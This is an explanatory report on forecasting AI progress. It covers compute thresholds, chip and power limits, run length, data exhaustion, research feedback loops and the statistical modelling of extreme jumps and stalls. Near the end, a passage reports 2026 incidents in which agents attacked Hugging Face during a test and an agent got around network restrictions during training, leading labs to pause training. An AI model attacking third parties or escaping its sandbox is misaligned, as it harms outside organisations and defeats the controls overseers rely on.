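Spending, training time and performance per dollar may rise together, or one may rise as another falls. If larger runs keep producing much better models, developers may spend more and train for longer. But they could also buy more chips because they can't usefully extend their runs, and heavy demand could raise chip prices and so reduce performance per dollar. The compute record is too short to measure these relations. A forecaster can instead sample a common cause first, such as whether AI revenue keeps growing, and then sample each factor from a range that depends on it.

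### Three cases for the number of large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses factors to forecast how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute. This matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The projection covers only notable models, those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or otherwise important.

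The calculation has four steps:

1. Project the compute of the largest run from cluster cost, performance per dollar and run length.
2. Take the historical distribution of other models' compute relative to the largest run, and adjust it to give the assumed number of models near the top.
3. Draw as many models from this distribution as the assumed yearly total.
4. Count the models above the threshold.

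Epoch varied three inputs to create conservative, median and aggressive cases. A model counts as near the largest run if it uses more than a tenth of that run's compute.

| Case | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | 235 |
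| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | 528 |

In the conservative case, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress stops further growth. In the median case, past trends continue. In the aggressive case, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers train models near the frontier.

Which inputs matter most depends on the compute threshold. By 2030, 10²⁶ FLOP is an ordinary size for a notable model, so the number of models that reach it depends mostly on how many models there are in total and how compute is spread among them. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the size of the largest clusters matters much more. The first model of that size appears in 2027 in the aggressive case, 2028 in the median case and 2029 in the conservative case.

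Epoch gave these cases no probabilities, so they aren't percentiles. Each case has an 80% interval, but it covers only uncertainty in performance per dollar, run length and the shape of the compute distribution. The conservative case sets all three main inputs low, although Epoch notes that low investment and few frontier developers won't necessarily occur together. The projection also leaves out interactions between investment, hardware progress and run length.

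The conservative case may already underestimate spending. In late 2026 the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If performance per dollar has roughly doubled since the H100, that capacity would cost about $18 billion to $36 billion. The conservative case doesn't reach $30 billion until 2030. However, that figure is for the cluster used in a single training run, and a developer may not use the whole site for one run.

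### Power and chips

Epoch's first draft had a $300 billion cluster in the median case and a $2 trillion cluster in the aggressive one. Adding up the electricity for all the projected training runs gave unreasonably high totals, a problem that extending the compute trend alone would not have revealed. Epoch therefore reduced the clusters to $200 billion and $1 trillion. Even with these smaller clusters, training in 2030 would need about 50 gigawatts in the median case and 700 in the aggressive one. Epoch expected all AI data centres worldwide to have around 100 gigawatts by then, and called the aggressive case plausible but unlikely.

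Figures from 2026 suggest that chip supply could also limit growth. If training compute grows 5x a year and run length grows 1.4x, the computing power behind the largest run must grow about 3.6x a year. The computing power of chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5x a year, so the largest run needs a share of new supply that grows about 1.4x a year. Starting from 5%, that share would reach 50% in six and a half years. If runs stopped getting longer but training compute still grew 5x a year, that share would reach 50% in just over three years.

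The largest sites are growing more slowly than this. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 about 14 months earlier, or growth of roughly 2.2 times a year. Even if run length also grows 1.4 times a year, the compute used for a training run at a single site would grow only about 9 times in two years, well below the middle value of 23 in the worked product. Growth could be higher because developers can train across several sites and may build a larger one that isn't yet public.

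A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites that will operate in late 2028 should already be planned or under construction. A forecaster can list them and estimate how many will be late or cancelled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

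To include such a limit in a scenario set, the forecaster takes the lower of two values in each scenario, the compute developers want and the compute supply allows. Suppose supply allows at most 30-fold growth in the worked example that multiplies independent factors. About 29% of scenarios would exceed that limit, so they all end at 30. The median stays at 23, but the 95th percentile falls from 51 to 30. A precise limit therefore makes the upper end misleadingly sharp, so it is better to draw the limit from a range also.

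### How long a training run can usefully be

Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models that run length has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Very long runs become wasteful because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on a fixed date achieves effective compute proportional to

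L × e^(−gL)

The first term is the benefit of training for longer, and the second is the loss from starting with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best training length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch repeatedly sampled a growth trend for training run length and a maximum length, then calculated when the trend would reach the maximum. The sampled maximum ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The median date for reaching it was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length stopped growing at that point and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, or 13-fold over two years instead of 25-fold.

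A developer with a good reason to train for longer than the best length might well do so, because in the formula a run twice that length loses only 26% of its effective compute. The best length depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 10 times a year, which would reduce the best length to 4.6 months. On the other hand, Epoch's calculation assumes a fixed set of chips, and developers may be able to add new ones during a run.

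Epoch assumes slower growth in run length in its model-count projection than in its other analysis, even before any limit is reached. In the median case, run length starts at 100 days and grows about 13% a year. The rate is lower partly because competition rewards frequent releases.

### Running out of human text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

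A simple calculation gives similar dates. A common rule for efficient training is to increase model size and data in equal proportion, so data grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 5 times a year, data grows 2.2 times. Starting from the 36 trillion tokens estimated for Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, a data set would reach 100 trillion tokens in August 2026, 300 trillion in December 2027 and 1,000 trillion in mid-2029. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock of text changes the date it runs out by less than three years, and finding twice as much text delays that date by only ten months.

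Using all the text doesn't necessarily stop progress. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that text was unlikely to limit scaling before 2030, partly because developers were learning to train on AI-generated data, and that power and chips were more likely limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2026 to 2032 range, but calls it an open question whether other data can fully replace human text.

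The early end of that range has now arrived, and growth in the ECI frontier hasn't slowed. This is only weak evidence against an immediate data limit, because developers rarely disclose how much text they use and much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

For that kind of training, the scarce resource may be good tasks rather than text. Cunningham and colleagues describe two opposing views of how algorithmic progress relates to data. In the first, most progress lets developers get more from the same data, which would push the data limit further away. In the second, most apparent progress comes from better data, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. They found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data, which makes it hard to tell which view is right. A scenario set could include both views and assign each a probability by judgment.

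### AI that speeds up AI research

The factors so far mostly limit growth, but feedback could increase it. Better AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep accelerating progress without more human researchers or computing power. In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

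- The first is the percentage improvement in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort.
- The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
- The third is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the third at 6.5 from the relation between ECI scores and training compute. The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

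To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no speedup in February 2025 and use the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's engineers later reported. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point increased engineers' speed by about 9%. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

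A 9% increase per point makes the loop strength about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads, through better models, to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. Feedback below the threshold can more than double the effect of an improvement, but without new inputs the additional gains shrink toward zero.

Other plausible values can put the loop on either side of the threshold:

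| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 |
| The fourfold speedup applies to only a third of research inputs | 0.19 |
| Half of the speedup, a doubling, came with the last four ECI points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

The second row reflects an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. Engineers may also have overestimated their speedup, which would weaken the loop further. The third row matters because the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent effect may have been much larger. The last row uses the same high estimate of algorithmic progress as the run-length calculation, but research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower the result. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration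 "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They also consider a narrower acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other economically useful work. Capability might then rise quickly on coding benchmarks and more slowly elsewhere.

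### From feedback to simulated paths

The AI Futures Project has used simulations to forecast dates from these ideas. Its early model accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI taking over AI research, whose early predictions can now be compared with events. *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes how the model started from METR's time horizon and gave each uncertain quantity a probability distribution. These quantities included the current doubling time and the horizon at which an AI system could match the best human programmers. The model also allowed the trend to speed up as AI helped with research, or to slow down because of diminishing returns. Each simulation drew one value for every quantity and calculated an arrival date.

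One expert's 80% range for the required horizon ran from 16 to 4,000 working hours, a span of eight doublings that would take almost five years at seven months per doubling. The simulation's median date for a superhuman coder was October 2027, December 2028 or January 2032, depending on whose judgements it used.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the early model in December 2025. It simulates progress in three stages, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) lists as automating coding, automating research taste and the intelligence explosion. Research taste is the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, and an intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do the research themselves. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the early model did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research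 less before that point.

More detail doesn't necessarily make such a model more reliable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The note's criticism is that the larger model's date for automated coding depends too heavily on how fast the time horizon's doubling time shrinks.

Feedback is a reason to include some ECI scenarios in which the pace doubles and stays high, and others in which it doubles only briefly. Their probabilities still have to come from judgement. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on other forecasting questions, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate most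 of the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues used.

### Physical inputs and judged ranges

The review by Sarma and colleagues, published by RAND in April 2026, covers the wider debate about forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review says compute-based models make assumptions explicit and connect them to measurable quantities, but small changes in uncertain inputs can move their forecasts by decades. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 model put the median arrival of advanced AI around 2050, and versions with updated inputs now give dates around 2030. According to the review, nobody has systematically replicated the most influential models or tried to find where they fail.

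Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals, and specific AGI dates as weak ones. By that standard, factors are better used to forecast training compute two years ahead than to predict a date for automated research, because the compute forecast relies on chips and buildings that people can count. But investment is not independent evidence about AI progress, because companies spend more when they expect rapid progress, and forecasters then cite that spending as a reason to expect it.

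Epoch tested its model-count projection on past data. Forecasts made with data up to 2022 missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of 5 across four compute thresholds, and forecasts made with data up to 2019 missed by an average of 8.5. In these tests, Epoch extended the overall trend in training compute instead of calculating compute from investment, performance per dollar and run length. The results support the method for counting models, but they don't show that splitting compute into factors improves the forecast.

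Splitting compute growth into factors makes conditional forecasts possible. Sarma and colleagues recommend these because a planner can learn little about the effect of a decision from a single probability. In the worked example, holding run length at its present level lowers the middle forecast from 23-fold to 17-fold growth. A developer could make up the difference with a cluster that costs 1.4 times as much, if the chips and power are available.

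## How well scenario sets represent rare extremes

Planners often care most about the extremes of a scenario set. A safety team needs to know how far the frontier could rise in one quarter, and a company that borrows to build data centres needs to know how long progress could stall. A short record is least helpful for these questions. A change that happens on average once in 20 quarters has a 51% chance of being absent from a 13-quarter record.

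### What counts as an extreme

An extreme can be defined as a real change that falls outside the central 90% of a forecast made beforehand, so whether a change is extreme depends on what the forecaster knew. A Student-t forecast based on the four ECI gains recorded by the end of March 2024 gives about a 1% chance of a gain as large as the 3.1 points that followed. Today, 3.1 points would be a slightly slow quarter. Based on the nine quarters since the break, the central 90% for one quarter runs from 0.7 to 7.2 points, which includes even the record gain of 6.6. Four such gains in a row would be extreme, because they total 26.4 points and the central 90% for a year ends at about 23.

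Measurement error can look like a jump. In the July 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, which is almost 12 points wide and nearly twice the largest quarterly gain. If the previous quarter's leading score of 157.9 were exact, the improvement could be anything from 0.5 to 12.4 points. The true range is probably narrower, because an error in the difficulty of a shared test affects both models. One check is to wait for a second developer to reach the same level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro, so the rise is unlikely to be due to a lucky score.

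A value can also be accurately measured but come from a different process, like the Go-playing systems in the compute record. Or it can be a normal part of a series that grows in steps. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A similar step could come with each new generation of chips, even though the doubling might look extreme on its own.

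Extremes are hardest to represent at the first sign of a break in the trend. Suppose the ECI frontier gains 8 points next quarter. The two-year gain would be 36 points if the pace then returned to 4 points a quarter, or 64 if the pace had doubled for good. No test can distinguish these cases after one quarter, so a scenario set needs both kinds of path.

Extremes also occur in the other direction, where a frontier series' equivalent of a crash is a long wait for a new leader, such as the 352 days GPT-4 led. If a new leader were equally likely to arrive on any day, and the median lead were about seven weeks, as it has been since then, only one lead in 145 would last that long. The chance of at least one such lead among 17 would be 11%. Either waits vary more than this model allows, or 2023 belonged to a different regime.

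### The chance of a new record

Resampling gives a quarterly ECI gain above 6.6 points a probability of zero. A short argument shows that this is wrong even if the future resembles the past perfectly. Suppose that the thirteen recorded quarters and the next four are interchangeable. Each of the 17 is then equally likely to contain the largest gain. Four of them are in the future, so the chance that at least one beats the record is 4/17, or 24%. In general, with n past quarters and m future ones,

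chance of a new record = m / (n + m)

For the next eight quarters, the chance is 8/21, or 38%. If only the nine quarters since the break are interchangeable with future quarters, the chance is 31% for the next four quarters and 47% for the next eight.

The argument works for any continuous distribution of gains, whether its tail is thin or thick, but it assumes that the gains are interchangeable. If the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was a one-off, the chance of beating the record of 6.6 is lower than 24%, and if progress is speeding up, the chance is higher. The formula also ignores the size of the new record, so a gain of 6.7 counts the same as a gain of 20.

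Adding up several quarters produces larger totals, but the method largely determines how likely they are:

| How the scenarios are made | Largest gain in a year | Its probability | Smallest gain in a year | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 quarters, drawn singly | 26.4 | 1 in 28,561 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 13 quarters, two-quarter blocks | 25.4 | 1 in 144 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 9 quarters, drawn singly | 26.4 | 1 in 6,561 | 8.0 | 1 in 6,561 |
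| Shifted years | 18.0 | 2 in 10 | 1.1 | 1 in 10 |

In the first row, a year reaches the highest total, 26.4 points, only if all four draws land on the same quarter of 2024. In the second row, a year reaches the highest total if the block containing both quarters of late 2024 is drawn twice. A year of at least 25.4 points is about 18 times as likely with blocks as with single draws, although both methods use the same thirteen numbers.

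### Why the bootstrap fails at the maximum

*Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (Bickel and Freedman, 1981) proves that the bootstrap works for many statistics as the sample grows, but also gives counter-examples where it fails. A standard counter-example is the largest or smallest value in a sample.

The proof in *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap*, a short set of notes, uses values spread evenly between zero and an unknown upper limit θ. The largest of n values, M, always falls a little short of θ. As n grows, the scaled gap n(θ − M) approaches an exponential distribution with mean θ, so a gap of exactly zero has no probability. The bootstrap tries to reproduce this gap by treating the sample as the whole population. M is then the upper limit, and the question becomes how far the largest resampled value falls short of M. But a resample of n values contains M itself with probability

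1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

This probability approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows. The bootstrap therefore gives a probability of about 63% that the gap is exactly zero, and collecting more data doesn't help.

With thirteen ECI gains, the largest value in a resample is 6.6 in 65% of cases, 6.1 in 24% and 4.7 in 8%, and it is never higher than 6.6. Yet if the gains were spread evenly below a fixed limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on that limit would be 8.3 points. Resampling works better for an average, which depends on all the values and changes only slightly if one of them is drawn twice.

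Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, examine two repairs. One is to draw resamples of m values from a record of n, with m much smaller than n. They report that this has worked in all known realistic examples of bootstrap failure, though it loses some precision where the ordinary bootstrap already works. But the theory requires m to be large and m/n to be close to zero. With thirteen quarters, a resample of four is already 31% of the record and still much too small. The method also only estimates how far the sample maximum is from the true maximum. It can't supply a scenario with a gain larger than any in the record.

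The other repair is to smooth the sample by adding a little noise to each draw. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, a draw from the thirteen gains exceeds 6.6 points about 6.6% of the time, close to the 1 in 14 (7.1%) expected for a single quarter if quarters are interchangeable. But the chance of a gain above 10 points is only about 1 in 34,000, and that figure comes entirely from the choice of noise.

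### The same problem in banking

Banks met this problem in historical simulation, which they often use to estimate value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) begins with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. With 250 days of history, the 1% value at risk is the third-largest daily loss. The crash became the largest loss in the sample, so the previous second-largest became the third-largest. Those previous second- and third-largest losses were nearly equal, so the estimated risk on 20 October was almost the same as before the crash.

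Giving recent days more weight fixes this for investors who owned shares, whose estimated risk rose to the size of the crash. The estimate didn't rise for investors who had bet against shares, because they profited from the crash and the method uses only losses. Resampling ECI gains has the same problem. A sudden jump in capability may mean that progress has become more erratic, with a greater chance of stalls as well, but adding the jump to the pool makes only fast quarters more common.

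Pritsker also tested filtered historical simulation, which rescales past changes to current volatility. The test used artificial exchange rates, so the true risk was known, and the method was given the correct volatility model. Each run used two years of daily data, about 500 values, to estimate the 1% value at risk over ten days. The method understated the risk about two-thirds of the time, by 10% on average, and overstated it 28% of the time, by about 9%. Simulating more paths would not have removed the bias.

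The likely cause is again the limited set of values that can be drawn. The lowest and highest of 500 values mark roughly the 0.2nd and 99.8th percentiles, so a new day has a 0.4% chance of falling outside them. A ten-day path has a 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 4%, chance of including at least one such day. These paths matter a great deal when estimating a 1% risk, because a large shock also raises volatility on the following days. Pritsker calls the results preliminary and suggests using longer histories or adding extreme values from a fitted model.

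For the ECI, this gap is far larger than 4%. The nine quarterly gains since the break range from 2.0 to 6.6 points. If the next four quarters are interchangeable with them, the chance that all four gains stay within that range is (9/13) × (8/12), or 46%. The chance that at least one falls outside it is therefore 54%, but scenarios resampled from those nine gains never include such a quarter.

### Extreme value theory

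Extreme value theory is a method for estimating the probability of values beyond the largest observation. It describes what the tails of very different distributions have in common, and there are two usual ways to apply it.

The block maxima method divides the record into equal periods and keeps the largest value from each. If the periods are long enough, the maxima of most common distributions approximately follow

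G(x) = exp( −[ 1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ ]^(−1/ξ) )

where G(x) is the chance that a period's maximum is at most x, μ sets the position and σ the spread. The shape parameter ξ determines how fast the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible value. If it is zero, the tail thins out exponentially, as with the normal distribution. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, and values several times larger than the record remain possible. These are the three classical types that Bickel and colleagues list.

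For the ECI, the three separate years starting in April 2023 have maxima of 1.1, 6.6 and 4.7 points. Fitting the formula's three adjustable values would use all three maxima and leave none to check the fit.

The threshold method makes better use of the data by keeping every value above a chosen level u. The amounts y by which they exceed it approximately follow

chance of exceeding u + y, once above u = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

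with the same ξ and a new σ. If ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ). With a threshold of 4 points, four of the thirteen ECI gains qualify: 4.6, 4.7, 6.1 and 6.6. They exceed it by 1.5 points on average. The next table keeps that average fixed and changes only the shape.

| Shape, ξ | Gain above 8 points in some quarter within two years | Above 10 points | Above 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
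| −0.5 (no gain above 8.5 is possible) | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 16% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 9% | 3.5% |

Four values are too few to show which row is right. They are about five times as likely under the first shape as under the last, which is weak evidence. The textbook standard error for ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. With k = 4 and ξ near zero, it is 0.5, so all three shapes are within one standard error of zero. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 100 values above the threshold, or 81 years of data at a rate of four every thirteen quarters.

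Even this calculation is optimistic, because the formula is for large samples and the two highest gains probably had the same cause. A lower threshold would give more values, but they would be less informative about the tail. Bickel and colleagues note that small changes in a distribution can completely change how its extremes behave. They also say that giving a resampled distribution tails of the right kind "is not immediate".

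The theory is still useful for checking a scenario set, because it shows that the tail's shape has little effect on the 95th percentile for one quarter but almost entirely determines the chance of a 15-point quarter. A forecaster can also combine the theory with the record rule. Each quarter, the simulation draws a new record with probability 1/14, taking its size from one of the three tails, and otherwise draws one of the thirteen past gains. The set then includes new records at a defensible rate, and rerunning the simulation with another tail shape shows how much the results depend on that choice.

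### Two Go-playing systems in the compute record

The record for training compute contains extreme values. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, used far more compute than other systems of their time. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI left both out when it estimated how growth in frontier compute had changed.

The analysis covers models released from 2010 to May 2024 that were among the ten largest when released. It finds that growth slowed around 2018. How much it slowed depends on whether the two Go systems are included and whether the fitted line can jump as well as change slope. The last column is the square of the yearly rate.

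| Data | Fitted line | BIC | Yearly growth since about 2018 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both Go systems | Bend only | 201.4 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| With both Go systems | Bend and jump | 195.1 | 4.4 times | 19 times |
| Without them | Bend only | 201.5 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| Without them | Bend and jump | 203.2 | 4.8 times | 23 times |

In the article's main text, the best fit with the Go systems included is a slowdown in 2018 followed by growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval from 2.8 to 4.1. In the appendix, a line that can also jump has a clearly lower BIC on the same data and gives a recent growth rate of 4.4 times a year. The 3.3 figure is low partly because of the outliers and partly because the line in that fit can't jump. Two very high points just before the bend raise the first part of the line, and the second part has to start from there.

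Epoch AI's headline growth rate is 4 to 5 times a year, or 16 to 25 times in two years. Epoch leaves out the Go systems because they are not typical of modern machine learning and because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. The headline rate agrees with separate estimates for all notable models, for large language models and for three leading companies. Epoch also checked it by starting from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At 4 times a year, compute would reach 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Growth of 3.3 times a year would have been too low by a factor of about 2.4 on both dates.

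Leaving the two systems out makes sense for estimating the trend in language models, but less so for estimating how often compute departs from its trend, because it removes the clearest departures on record. The argument about simulated games has also weakened since 2024, because developers now train language models partly on the models' own attempts at tasks.

A forecaster can estimate the trend without the Go systems, then add them to the scenarios as a separate event. The two systems came from one research programme, so they count as one event in 14.4 years. If such events occur at a constant rate, the chance of another within two years is about 13%. The 95% interval runs from under 1% to 54%, so the count is only a starting point for judgement.

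### Sudden changes in data, test scores and training

The supply of training data, by contrast, shrank suddenly. Many websites use a file named robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages they may copy. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, restrictions in these files closed about 5% of the collection's text to AI crawlers, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sites. A forecaster who resampled earlier years would have had almost no such closures to draw from.

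How extreme this change was depends on the series. Permission to copy fell sharply, but a robots.txt file is only a request, and developers still had older copies of the sites and could pay for access. The drop in permission therefore did not necessarily reduce the number of tokens used in training. Forecasters have to specify whether a data supply scenario describes legal access, available text or text actually used.

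In 2026 the largest jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% at its release in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. The two rises are similar in percentage points, at 30 and 33, but the first is more than three times as large when measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which suits an S-shaped curve.

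On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. The 37 extra points came from a change in test conditions, not progress over time. New benchmarks are also prone to large jumps because their creators choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero, below the steep part of the curve. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a particular ability can appear within months, but not that a combined index like the ECI will jump by a similar proportion.

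Extremes can appear in the effects of AI as well as in its test scores. Epoch AI reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Part of the rise may be a backlog, since Anthropic's partners had used the model before its public release. The June total could be a single spike or a lasting new level.

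The training pauses in 2026 were deliberate. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, an agent got around network restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

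Nothing comparable appears in the thirteen ECI quarters, but even an unprecedented event can have a small effect on a quarterly series. At 4 points a quarter, a two-week delay sets the frontier back about 0.6 points, well within the usual variation. If only one developer pauses, another may take the lead. A pause becomes an extreme for the ECI only if it lasts for months and covers most of the leading developers. A stop scenario should specify its length and who takes part.

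### Heavier tails

The simplest remedy is to draw future gains from a distribution with thicker tails. The next table uses the average and spread of gains over the nine quarters since the break, and includes the uncertainty in the average. Lower degrees of freedom mean thicker tails.

| Distribution of the next quarter's gain | Above 6.6 points | Above 10 points | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6% | 1 in 4,200 | 1% |
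| Student-t, 8 degrees of freedom | 8% | 1 in 250 | 3% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 11% | 1 in 50 | 5% |

All three distributions give a single quarter roughly the 10% chance of beating the record that it would have if the quarters were interchangeable, but their probabilities for a 10-point gain differ by a factor of more than 80. If the gains are normal, nine observations give eight degrees of freedom. Using three means judging that the gains themselves also have thick tails, which nine values can neither confirm nor rule out.

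Thicker tails do little to make long stops more likely. If quarters are independent, even the thickest distribution in the table gives four quarters without progress a chance of only about 1 in 125,000. A year like GPT-4's needs a common cause that slows progress in several quarters at once, so the forecaster has to add a slow regime or a pause. The Student-t distribution is also symmetrical, but real jumps and stops may not be equally likely.

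### Counting jumps in other technologies

Another remedy is to borrow the frequency of jumps from elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures jumps in years of progress. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has improved by two units a year. If it reaches 800 at the next observation, five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five and arrived 95 years early. The study calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure obvious.

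*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 12 of 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. It attributes all of these jumps to ten events that each contributed more progress than another century on the old trend would have. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of chess programs had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, though that comparison used only two years of earlier results.

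AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those passed a stricter test, the share would fall to 8%.

Turning such figures into a forecast for the next two years is harder because the result depends on whether jumps are counted per observation or per year. In the AI Impacts data, 1.4% of new observations were large, robust jumps, and there were 0.001 of them per year. The chance of at least one in two years is 11% if each ECI quarter counts as a new observation, but 0.2% if the yearly rate applies. The yearly rate is so low partly because some of the trends cover thousands of years with few observations. For a series with frequent releases, the rate per observation is probably more accurate,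 but the data don't prove this.

The definition of size doesn't carry over well either, because it divides a jump by past growth. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump in the ECI would be 140 points, and a 100-year jump would be 1,400. The record gain of 6.6 points is less than half a year of progress at that rate. A jump in a fast-growing series therefore has to be very large to count, though a much smaller one could still overwhelm a safety team.

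The number of jumps also depends on the trend chosen. Warship tonnage had eleven jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress when measured against a linear or exponential trend, and none against a hyperbolic one. A jump can also mark a lasting change of pace. A new material discovered in 1987 raised the highest temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. This supports including ECI scenarios in which a jump is followed by faster growth. The study covered only sudden advances, so it gives no base rate for stops.

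### Judged probabilities and stress scenarios

A forecaster can also add extreme paths directly and ask experts how likely they are. Each scenario in the resulting mixture comes from the ordinary, jump or stop set with a fixed probability. Suppose the ordinary yearly gain has a mean of 16 points and a standard deviation of 4, roughly what the nine quarters imply. A jump adds 15 points, and a stop leaves the frontier unchanged.

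| Probability of a jump, and the same for a stop | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 22.6 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 23.4 |
| 4% | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| 8% | 0 | 29.8 |

Raising the probability from 4% to 8% moves the lower percentile from 6.8 points to zero and the upper one up by 5 points. Few experts could say with confidence which of the two probabilities is right. The experts and superforecasters in METR's August 2025 study differed by more than a factor of two on the chance of the same acceleration. Averaging such answers hides a disagreement that changes the percentiles a lot, so it is better to publish results for several probabilities.

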